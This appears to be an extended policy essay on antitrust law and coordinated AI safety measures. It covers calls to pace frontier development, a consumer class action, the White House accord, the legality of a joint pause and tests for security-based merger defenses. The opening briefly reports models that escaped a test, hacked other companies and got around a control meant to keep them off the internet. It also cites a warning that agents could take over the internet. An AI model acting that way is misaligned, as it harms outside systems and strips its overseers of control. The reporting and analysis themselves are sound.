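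OpenAI's accident in July, when its models escaped a test and hacked other companies, made the idea more urgent. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

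The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Its signers included senior executives as well as researchers, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked for the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would require, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

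Amodei went further on September 12 in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that AI agents acting on their own could take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the other leading developers responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

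In the essay, Amodei asked developers to let outside evaluators into their offices to check their safety work. Anthropic promised its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found, and Altman said OpenAI would match this. Amodei also asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could legally hold certain safety conversations. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei thought government mediation would help, but governments only had to permit the talks.

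Any company can admit evaluators on its own, so the first request needed no waiver. Agreeing on a pace is much harder, and none of the executives said that day what pace would be slow enough or what would make a company stop.

### The defense bill and the consumers' lawsuit

Earlier in 2026, some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill, Gold (2026) reported on September 17 in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Congress treats that bill as must-pass, so legislators often attach measures to it that would struggle to pass alone. The companies could not yet rely on the exemption because Congress had not enacted it when they began to talk.

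Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 18, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in federal court in Northern California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want a jury trial, an injunction and three times the proven losses in damages. The alleged victims are people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

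According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint's factual sources are all executives' public statements or press reports. The consumers cite no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. On their theory, Amodei's essay was an offer and the replies to it were an acceptance. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent.

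The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether there was an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), companies do not violate Section 1 merely by watching one another and behaving alike. Four executives who say in public that they favor a slower pace may be doing no more than that. The private talks that Lehane confirmed are more damaging, but how much they help the plaintiffs depends on what the companies discussed. Sharing a method for testing models is very different from agreeing on a release date. The plaintiffs would also have to prove their loss by showing what better models the companies would have sold them without the alleged agreement.

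The waiver request itself is probably not an antitrust violation, because the Supreme Court held in two 1960s decisions that competitors may jointly lobby the government, even for a law that would limit competition. A jury might still hear about the request as evidence of what the companies believed they were doing. This gives a cautious company a reason not to ask for permission publicly, which is unfortunate because others can judge a public request more easily than a private one.

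### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Amodei and Musk. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of controls that the accord says developers of frontier models should establish:

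1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

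The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but it creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. A court therefore could not enforce the accord against a signer that skipped the outside audit, although the FTC can sue companies that deceive customers with false promises.

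None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train or release models. Gan's model of the race suggests that such an accord would not slow it, because each company still sets its own pace. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the accord's statement of the signers' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Several of the measures were already in place at the companies that signed. OpenAI had such controls in July, and its model got around one meant to keep it off the internet.

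The signers disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu notes that on the same day, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and the *New York Times* reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

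The accord did not solve the antitrust problem either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled on a case in which oil companies had together bought surplus gasoline to support its price. The companies argued that federal officials had known of the program and gone along with it, but the Court held that officials could not grant immunity that Congress had not authorized. A president's signature on a voluntary accord is more formal than that, but it is not a statute passed by Congress. Meetings on how to audit a model are probably legal under antitrust law. If the companies also discussed how long everyone should wait before the next release, they could not use Trump's signature as a defense.

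### Would an agreement to pause be legal?

In Felstead's analysis, a pause looks like a limit on output because it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Courts usually condemn such limits as illegal *per se*, or on their face, instead of judging them under the rule of reason.

Felstead applies this rule to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing it and would notify the other developers, who would pause work on similar models. Nobody would publish related research during the pause. Work would resume once the companies had analyzed the danger, added precautions and met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

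| Version of the scheme | What the companies promise | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides alone under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another to test, notify and pause | Considerable risk of *per se* illegality |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | More defensible, but one company's failed test still stops another's sales |
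| Legal requirement | Compliance with a law that orders a pause | No violation |

In the June article, he mainly argues that the features that make a pause effective also make it legally dangerous. A company will stop only if it believes its rivals have stopped, so the scheme needs firm commitments, notices, inspection and penalties for cheating. A plaintiff would use each of these to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would carry less legal risk, but companies would be much less likely to keep to it.

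The companies could argue for the rule of reason. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court declined to apply the *per se* rule because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some limits, such as the size of the field and the number of players. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests might support a similar argument for AI. The comparison is strained because companies can build and sell AI models without agreeing on anything. It would be stronger if insurers refused to cover, or customers refused to buy, frontier models that had not been tested under a common scheme.

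Even under the rule of reason, the companies might lose, because the engineers' case suggests that judges will not accept safety as a benefit to competition. Felstead sees some merit in treating AI differently, since the possible harms are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. A court might look more favorably on a pause that was monitored and triggered by a failed test. But he expects a company's general counsel to worry less about the final ruling than about years of litigation, including class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy. The consumers' September lawsuit came less than three months after he wrote this.

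OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a careful project and start helping it, which may carry a similar risk. Felstead argues that stopping without helping would be lawful, but helping presumably requires the other company's consent, and the two together could amount to an agreement to restrict output. The charter's conditions are so loose that OpenAI may never have to act on the promise.

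### What the law already allows

Of the kinds of cooperation people propose, a pause is the hardest to defend under antitrust law. Testing one another's models, reporting accidents, sharing safety methods and lending computing power for safety work are easier to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of scrutiny. He thinks most such cooperation would probably survive in court, but that legal uncertainty still discourages it.

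Miller, who writes from a law firm, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for collective safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Existing law offers at least four routes, which differ in how much protection they give and against whom.

A company can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and request a business review letter stating how the department would respond. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to answer. AI companies can request a letter, but Felstead suspects that they have not done so because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before. A favorable letter states only the department's present intention and does not prevent later suits by the department, consumers or state attorneys general.

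Congress passed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 to cover joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. Under the Act, courts must weigh a research venture's effects instead of condemning it *per se*. Members that notify the Justice Department and the FTC face only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, and a defendant that wins can recover its legal fees in some cases. The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so Felstead thinks it would protect companies that designed safety tests together or shared measures of how well a model resists attack.

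But the Act does not protect agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of a member's products, as a joint delay of releases would. It also generally excludes restrictions on members' other research, so it would not cover an agreement to halt training. Felstead proposes that Congress add an exception for pauses tied to a specific safety trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous ability, with a time limit and outside review.

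**Standard-setting.** A 2004 amendment gave similar protection to organizations that develop voluntary standards through open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part. Six companies meeting privately under the White House accord would probably not qualify, though they could take their proposals to an organization that does. A standard could specify how to test a model and what counts as a failure. Felstead asks whether a shared auditor could count as a standard-setting body, which might make the third version of the pause easier to defend, but he leaves the question open.

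Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president consult industry and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defense. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defense against antitrust claims, including private ones. Before an agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. Officials also supervise the meetings. In 2020 the government used the section to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic.

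This is the only one of the four routes that could plausibly cover a real pause. It resembles the joint planning by officials and telephone companies after the breakup of AT&T. The law defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, which AI agents loose on the internet would threaten. But the president would have to want the agreement, and an administration that regards speed as the country's best defense against China is unlikely to approve one.

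Congress could also write a new exemption. A 2015 law exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information and assistance related to the risks of frontier models. Its draft would let the Justice Department and the FTC sue to stop cooperation that harmed competition. This is close to the narrow waiver Amodei described. It would protect discussions more clearly than agreements to stop work, so the companies might be able to talk safely but not act on what they decided.

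The agencies could give some reassurance without Congress. Until December 2024, they had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors, under which they presumed that some research ventures were lawful if at least three other independent efforts could take their place. That test would rarely help if most of the leading AI developers joined one venture. The agencies have since asked the public what should replace the guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect AI safety work.

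An American exemption would also apply only in the United States. Constantin points out that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. The same companies sell in Europe, so a pause lawful in the United States could still expose them to a European antitrust case.

### The case against the request

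FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His doubts do not come from general hostility to cooperation, since he voted in 2024 against withdrawing the guidelines on collaboration among competitors.

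The two requests are compatible if the exemption is meant to cover the time before a law takes effect. But Felstead points out that the companies would need no exemption if Congress ordered every frontier developer to stop when a model crossed a defined threshold. A company that lobbied hard for the exemption and halfheartedly for the law would confirm Ferguson's suspicion. Amodei had asked in June that the government be able to block unsafe models, which is evidence in Anthropic's favor.

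The Trump administration described the companies' effort as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect their position from challengers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would permit much more than certain conversations, and the broader it is, the easier it would be to misuse.

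A slowdown among the leading companies would give their challengers time to catch up, so it would protect the leaders only if it also bound the challengers, for example through standards that smaller developers could not afford to meet. The more obvious danger is that a slowdown would save the leaders money whether or not it made anyone safer. Suppose four companies each spend $20 billion a year on training, mainly to keep up with one another. If all four agree to spend $10 billion, none loses customers to the others and together they save $40 billion a year. From outside, it would be hard to tell a sincere pause from a cartel without checking what the companies did with the time and money.

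Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue that the companies can structure safety talks without one. The existing routes support their argument for talks and joint testing, but much less for a binding pause, where a company's lawyers have good reason to want protection. The lawsuit in September also makes the fear of private suits harder to dismiss as a pretext, although an early complaint is little evidence of whether the plaintiffs will win.

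On the night of Amodei's essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies bend regulation to their own benefit. He is right that they legally could, since a company that decides alone to slow down does not violate antitrust law. OpenAI had paused its training in July.

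The companies answer that slowing down alone does not work, because the others keep going and the least careful of them may end up in front. Race models support this. In Gan's model, one cautious company out of three reduces the danger far less than a common rule does. But a company could still meet part of Sacks's challenge by announcing the conditions under which it would stop and inviting others to adopt them. It would lose little if nobody followed, as long as it promised to stop only if its rivals did too. However, such a promise begins to look like an offer, which is how the consumers' lawyers describe Amodei's essay.

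### How long a pause could last

Sacks and other critics also said that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei accepted that China limits how much American companies can slow down. He wrote that they could slow only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

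Suppose the American lead is four months, within the range of recent estimates, and Chinese developers keep going at full speed. A complete pause would use up the lead in four months. If American companies instead worked at half speed, the lead would last eight months, but they would make four months of progress in that time, so the delay would still be only four months. Felstead cites an estimate by METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. On these figures, a pause could delay American companies by at most roughly one doubling in task length before Chinese developers caught up.

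Those months could still be useful if a company spent them repairing a specific fault, as Anthropic did when it froze changes to its training tasks in April. Chinese developers might also slow down somewhat if they had fewer new American models to copy. But in Gan's model, most of the benefit comes from a long, steady slowdown, and a few months would not be enough for that.

Anthropic's June essay had set a higher standard for a pause than the September essay. In it, Anthropic said a meaningful pause would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with a way for each to verify that the others had stopped. Nobody has built such a verification system. An American antitrust waiver could make it easier for American companies to work on one together, but Chinese developers would also have to accept the system.

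## How a regulator could test the claim

A company can make the protective monopoly argument to a merger authority, to a judge choosing a remedy, or to officials considering a waiver. In most earlier cases, the people who heard it accepted or rejected it without checking whether the protection was real. Competition authorities have methods for checking similar promises, such as a claim that a merger will cut costs. To use them for AI, a regulator could turn the five steps of the argument into questions, add one about who can end the arrangement, and ask for specific evidence on each.

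| Question | Evidence that would support the claim | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the worse actor, and when would it arrive? | A named rival or type of attacker, and a dated forecast of when it will have a specific ability | The rival already has the ability, or the date keeps moving |
| How exactly does dominance delay it? | The customers, chips or staff that the worse actor would otherwise get, and the months it would gain from them | The rival lives on a protected home market or state money |
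| Is the favored company safer? | Outsiders' tests of the company and its competitors | Only the company's own reports |
| How long does the protection last? | Measurements of past leads, and a record of what the company did with them | Rivals have usually caught up sooner than the company predicted |
| Would a rule for all companies do the same? | A reason why the rule would fail | The rule already works |
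| Who can withdraw the favor? | An end date, and a body with no stake in the company | Nobody, or one official |

A forecast that a Chinese developer will release a model able to carry out complete cyberattacks by next June can be checked in June, while a forecast that "China will catch up" can't be proven wrong for years. To test the claim that dominance helps, the regulator should also ask for an estimate of how much sooner the rival would reach that capability if the government refused the company special treatment. The officials who supported Qualcomm in 2019 never made such an estimate.

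Outside tests have to compare the right companies, so if two American developers want to merge, the tests should compare them with their American competitors. Tests of how hard it is to steal a company's model matter as much as tests of how the model behaves. A regulator would have to repeat both kinds of test after granting the favor, because a company that faces less competition may make less effort. Recent estimates put the lead at about three to seven months, so a company that promises a one-year lead should explain what has changed.

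### Who has to prove it

In an American merger case, the government must first show that the merger would probably harm competition, which it can often do with market shares. The merging companies must then respond with evidence. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) divides the burden of proof similarly for agreements between companies. The authority or party alleging a violation must prove it, and a company that invokes a defense must prove that defense. According to an article on the legal website Mondaq, the EU's 2026 draft merger guidelines explicitly applied the same division to mergers for the first time.

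An AI company that makes the protective monopoly argument should bear the burden of proof, because it knows its own lead, security and plans better than anyone else and profits if an official wrongly accepts the argument. The company may know less than the government about a foreign rival, so intelligence agencies should supply their own assessment, but the regulator should reject the claim if neither the company nor the agencies can support it.

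This rule will sometimes reject a true claim, and the mistake could do great harm if the danger is a catastrophe. A regulator can reconsider a refusal if the company brings better evidence, but mergers and catastrophes are both hard to undo. When the danger is plausible but the company's solution is unproven, the regulator should therefore look for a measure that can start quickly and end easily, such as a limit on releasing one kind of model.

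### Efficiencies and failing firms

The closest American tests are in the 2023 merger guidelines of the Justice Department and the FTC, which the FTC's chair, Ferguson, kept in force in February 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rebuttal Evidence Showing That No Substantial Lessening of Competition Is Threatened*, a chapter of those guidelines, deals with "efficiencies", the savings and improvements that companies expect from a merger. It cites Supreme Court decisions, including the Philadelphia bank case, for the rule that possible savings are no defense to an illegal merger. Companies may still argue that the benefits would prevent any serious loss of competition, but they must show four things:

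1. The merger would produce the benefits and nothing less would. If a contract, a different buyer or the company's own growth could achieve them, they do not count.
2. Someone has verified them by a reliable method that does not depend on the companies' own predictions.
3. They would prevent the loss of competition, within a short time, in the market that the merger affects.
4. They do not come from forcing worse terms on suppliers or other trading partners.

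The first two requirements would work well for testing an AI company's claim. The agencies also give more weight to evidence that companies produced before the government challenged the merger, which would help separate a real plan from one lawyers wrote later. But most security claims would fail the third requirement, because the agencies give no credit for benefits outside the affected market. For example, a hospital that escapes a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the merging companies. An American agency that believed such a claim would still have to leave it to Congress or an official with the power to weigh it.

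The failing-firm defense allows a merger when the company for sale would soon stop competing anyway. The merging companies must show that the seller probably faces business failure, that it has little or no prospect of reorganizing in bankruptcy, and that the buyer is the only one available. Losses and falling sales are not enough. The seller must have made a real effort to find a buyer that would harm competition less, and any offer above what its assets would sell for outside the market counts as a reasonable alternative.

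The failing-firm defense is useful because it addresses what would happen without the merger and relies on evidence such as debts and letters from other bidders. If an AI company said it had to buy a struggling rival to keep the rival's models and engineers from ending up with someone dangerous, a regulator could ask for proof that the rival was failing and that no safer buyer existed. The government could also block a dangerous buyer directly, as it did when Broadcom bid for Qualcomm.

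### The four conditions of Article 101(3)

European law has a test for agreements between competitors, which is more relevant to a joint pause than the merger rules are. Article 101(1) of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, and Article 101(3) makes an exception. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004), which use the article's old number, set out its four conditions:

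- The agreement improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in the agreement is indispensable to achieving it.
- The companies do not gain the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products.

legalblog.ie's *Commission Guidelines [EU]* notes that an agreement must meet all four conditions. The companies do not need permission in advance, but the exception protects them only while the conditions hold, so a company could not rely in 2028 on a danger that had passed in 2027.

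The Commission considers agreements to limit output so likely to cause harm that it need not prove any actual effect. But such agreements can still qualify for exemption under Article 101(3), so European law gives companies more room to defend a pause than the American *per se* rule does. The third condition, that the agreement be indispensable, would probably be the hardest to meet. A private agreement would fail it if each developer could safely delay its own dangerous model, or if a law could order the delay. A pause limited to one dangerous ability would more easily meet the fourth condition, since the companies would still compete on price and everything else. To meet the second, the companies would have to explain why greater safety made up for customers' temporary loss of better models.

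The guidelines also say that a supplier may sometimes forbid its distributors to sell a dangerous product to certain users when this is objectively necessary for safety or health. Such a restraint may fall outside the ban. A developer could make a similar argument for requiring cloud companies to sell a powerful hacking model only to vetted defenders.

The European Commission has long been able to clear a merger whose benefits outweigh its harm, but as of May 2026 it had never cleared one on that ground, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026). The draft guidelines asked companies to present a "theory of benefit" and let security count as a benefit, but the benefits still had to reach the customers the merger would otherwise harm. Lawyers at Linklaters wrote that resilience, innovation and sustainability mattered only as far as they were relevant to competition.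 The final guidelines include instructions on benefits that take longer to appear, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026).

### Britain's public-interest interventions

Britain separates the competition question from the political one. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examines whether a merger would substantially lessen competition. According to a 2016 account published by the OECD, the secretary of state, a government minister, can issue an "intervention notice" if a merger raises a public interest issue specified in law. The CMA then reports, and the minister decides whether the merger is against the public interest, under the section of the Enterprise Act reproduced in Better Regulation's *Decision of Secretary of State in public interest cases*. The minister must accept the CMA's findings on competition, so a government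 that wants the merger can't deny any harm to competition that the CMA finds.

Ashurst's *UK merger control* lists the current grounds on which ministers can intervene in a merger as media concerns, the stability of the financial system and public health emergencies. Ministers rarely intervene. The best-known example of a minister allowing a merger despite harm to competition is Lloyds TSB's purchase of HBOS, a large mortgage lender close to collapse, in 2008. The Office of Fair Trading, one of the CMA's predecessors, warned that the merger could reduce competition in current accounts, mortgages and banking for small firms in Scotland. Ministers added financial stability to the list in October and approved the deal a week later, without the full investigation that would normally follow.

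Anyone could see what the government had given up for stability and which minister was responsible. But openness did not guarantee a careful decision. HBOS's bad loans severely damaged Lloyds, and taxpayers ended up owning about 43 percent of the combined bank. The European Commission made Lloyds sell more than 600 branches as a condition of the state aid.

An American version would need a statute. The FTC or the Justice Department would publish its finding on competition, and a named cabinet secretary could then allow the merger on a ground Congress had listed in advance. The secretary would have to publish reasons, and a court could review the decision. The essay in the Network Law Review also proposes "override" mechanisms for security concerns that antitrust law can't accommodate. The Pentagon's published letter on the Boeing and Lockheed rocket venture came fairly close to this. Britain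 would no longer be a good model for an AI merger defended on security grounds, because in January 2022 national security moved to a separate law, under which the government usually publishes much less of its reasoning.

### An invented merger

Suppose five companies sell frontier AI models. Alder has 40 percent of the market, Birch 25, Cedar 20, Dogwood 10 and Elm 5. Alder asks to buy Cedar, saying the combined company would be better able to stay ahead of China.

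The European Commission applied the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, to Siemens and Alstom, and American regulators use it too. The HHI is 1,000 for ten equal companies and 10,000 for a monopoly. In this market it is 40² + 25² + 20² + 10² + 5² = 2,750. If Alder buys Cedar, it becomes 60² + 25² + 10² + 5² = 4,350.

| Buyer of Cedar | Buyer's new share | HHI | Increase |
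|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 2,750 | |
| Alder | 60% | 4,350 | 1,600 |
| Birch | 45% | 3,750 | 1,000 |
| Dogwood | 30% | 3,150 | 400 |
| Elm | 25% | 2,950 | 200 |

The American agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and either brings the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30 percent of the market. The 2010 guidelines set the thresholds at an HHI of 2,500 and an increase of 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Alder's purchase far exceeds all of these thresholds. The companies can still rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the higher the figures are, as the law firm Cravath notes.

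If Cedar is going bankrupt, Alder might use the failing-firm defense. But an acceptable offer from Elm would defeat it, since Elm's purchase would raise the HHI by only 200. Even if Cedar closed and its customers spread among the others in proportion to their size, the HHI would be about 3,670, well below the 4,350 that Alder's purchase would produce. (The market would lose Cedar's chips and models, though, at least for a while.)

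Alder may reply that the market is worldwide. A court accepted such an argument when the software company Oracle bought PeopleSoft, and the judge counted Germany's SAP as part of a world market, as the Network Law Review essay recalls. Suppose that ten Chinese developers have 2 percent each of the wider market. The five American shares then shrink to 32, 20, 16, 8 and 4 percent, and the merger raises the HHI from 1,800 to 2,824, so the presumption still applies. The reply also undermines Alder's security claim, because if Chinese models are good enough substitutes to hold Alder's prices down, the worse actor has already largely caught up.

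### What three more months are worth

Alder says that its lead over the best Chinese developer would grow from six months to nine because Cedar's chips would let it run more experiments. The regulator should ask for planning documents from before the merger and for evidence of how much past progress came from computing power. It should also ask whether Alder could rent chips instead, because a benefit that Alder could get from a rental contract should not count as a benefit of the merger.

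Suppose all of this is true, but there is an even chance that the Chinese developer copies or steals whatever Alder gains. The expected gain then falls from three months of extra lead to one and a half. If the merger raises prices by $5 billion a year in total, whether or not the gain is copied, each month of extra lead must be worth about $3.3 billion a year to the public for the merger to break even. Without the risk of copying, about $1.7 billion would be enough.

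The loss from theft could also exceed the gain. A thief who takes the finished model wipes out Alder's entire lead, and this could happen even without the merger. The table shows the average lead in that case.

| Arrangement | Lead if nobody steals the model | Chance of theft | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 6 months | 50% | 3 months |
| Merger | 9 months | 50% | 4.5 months |
| Merger that attracts more thieves | 9 months | 67% | 3 months |
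| No merger, better security | 6 months | 25% | 4.5 months |

The merger still adds a month and a half on average if the risk of theft stays the same. If the larger company is such an attractive target that the risk rises to two-thirds, the merger adds nothing. Halving the risk of theft without a merger adds as much time as the merger would, and leaves five competitors.

To make sure Alder spent the extra time on safety, the regulator would need a promise that outsiders could check, such as six more weeks of testing before each release or six weeks of early access for hospitals and software makers.

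### Release review

The government can also give defenders some time by asking every developer to share new models before release. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which ones count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order asks developers to give the government access to those models 30 days before release and to share them early with selected operators of critical infrastructure. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order doesn't require a license or safety tests and doesn't let the government stop a release. A separate clearinghouse helps companies find and repair software flaws.

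Thirty days is less than the month and a half that Alder's merger offers on average, but defenders would get it for every covered model whose developer takes part, without depending on one company's generosity. However, the review covers hacking but not biological weapons, and Chinese developers have no reason to submit their models.

Critics think the review is voluntary in name only. They point to the export controls on Anthropic's models, which came ten days after Trump signed the order, and to the limited release of GPT-5.6. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" to launch that model broadly. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and kept it secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement functionally equivalent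 to a licensing regime, without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank accepts that the government may have had legitimate reasons to act against Mythos, but warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or secretly give one political party early access.

This criticism matters for the protective monopoly argument because an official who can delay one developer by a few months can create a national champion without a merger, and without anyone having to prove that the champion is safer. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. A legal test would also need published criteria, so that a developer could tell why it had to wait when its rival did not. Some of the hacking tests would have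 to stay secret, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train for the test.

### Security standards and expiring conditions

A security standard would deal with theft more directly than a merger would. It could require every developer of a very capable model to limit how many employees can copy it, check outside vendors, and pay independent experts to try to steal it. Outsiders reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a vendor, so the standard would have to cover suppliers as well. It would not stop distillation, in which customers do the copying, so developers would also need to check who opens large numbers of accounts.

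The main drawback is cost, because Elm would have to buy much the same protection as Alder with an eighth of the sales. Alder might lobby for an expensive standard for that reason. A regulator could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to models above a certain level of ability and by offering smaller companies access to secure government computing centers.

If a regulator still thinks that Alder and Cedar should combine some of their work, it can approve a temporary contract instead of a merger. Alder could rent a quarter of Cedar's chips for two years while Cedar kept selling its own models. The arrangement would then end unless Alder showed that the lead had grown, that outside tests still rated it safer than its competitors, and that it had kept its promises to defenders. An end date works much better for a contract than for a merger, because the staff and software of merged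 companies are hard to separate after two years.

Somebody must be able to refuse the renewal. The FTC would have been a safer choice when it was more independent of the president. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision has left it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. A president could therefore extend a favor for a friendly company, or threaten to end it when the company criticized him. An automatic end date in the law would reduce the first danger, because extending the favor would take a public decision. To reduce the second, the law could let the company sue if the government ended the arrangement early without showing that a condition had not been met.

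In European law, an agreement loses its protection under Article 101(3) once it stops meeting the conditions. A customer or competitor can argue this in a national court, so enforcement doesn't depend on one official. The exception is an agreement under a block exemption, a regulation that covers a whole category of agreements. National courts can't strike down such an agreement in a private lawsuit. Only the Commission or a national competition authority can withdraw the exemption's benefit, and only for the future.

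### Expertise and classified evidence

Competition agencies employ lawyers and economists, few of whom could judge how hard it is to steal a model or how quickly a Chinese developer is improving. In 1981 the Pentagon accepted AT&T's technical claims partly because nobody at its communications agency could check them, so competition agencies have reason to hire technical experts. Under its published guidance, the CMA sometimes brings in a consultant who specializes in the industry, and gives the merging companies a short time to object to the choice. An American agency could borrow staff from CAISI, the government's AI testing center, and pay for outside tests. Many experts have worked for the leading developers or own their shares, so competitors and customers should also be able to object to the choice of expert.

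The agency also has less to work out than the objection suggests. For Alder's merger, it would need to know whether Cedar's chips were available to rent, how long earlier leads had lasted, and whether an expert team could break into Alder's systems, but it wouldn't need a theory of how AI will develop. The rocket venture raised equally technical questions, and the Pentagon answered them in a public letter.

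Secret evidence is a more serious obstacle. A company may not want competitors to see its unreleased models, and intelligence agencies can't publish how they know what a Chinese laboratory is doing. The CMA has a procedure that deals with the first problem. It publishes an interim report with the confidential parts removed, allows at least 21 days for comments, and gives the full text to a few of the companies' outside lawyers and economists in a "confidentiality ring". Deliberately misleading the CMA at a hearing is a crime.

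State secrets need more protection than business secrets, but claims that rely on them can still be challenged. American courts already let lawyers with security clearances handle classified evidence in some cases. A regulator could give a clearance to an expert whose job was to argue against the company's claim. Secrecy rules prevented that kind of challenge to Groves's forecast of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb.

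The government could also publish a forecast without the evidence behind it. A statement such as "We think there is a 70 percent chance that a Chinese developer will have this ability by next June" reveals little about sources, and anyone can check it next June. If even the date would reveal too much, an inspector general, who investigates an agency from within, could keep the forecast sealed until the date had passed. If a company or agency refuses to show its evidence even to an opponent with a security clearance, the regulator should treat the claim as unproven and rule against the company, which bears the burden of proof.
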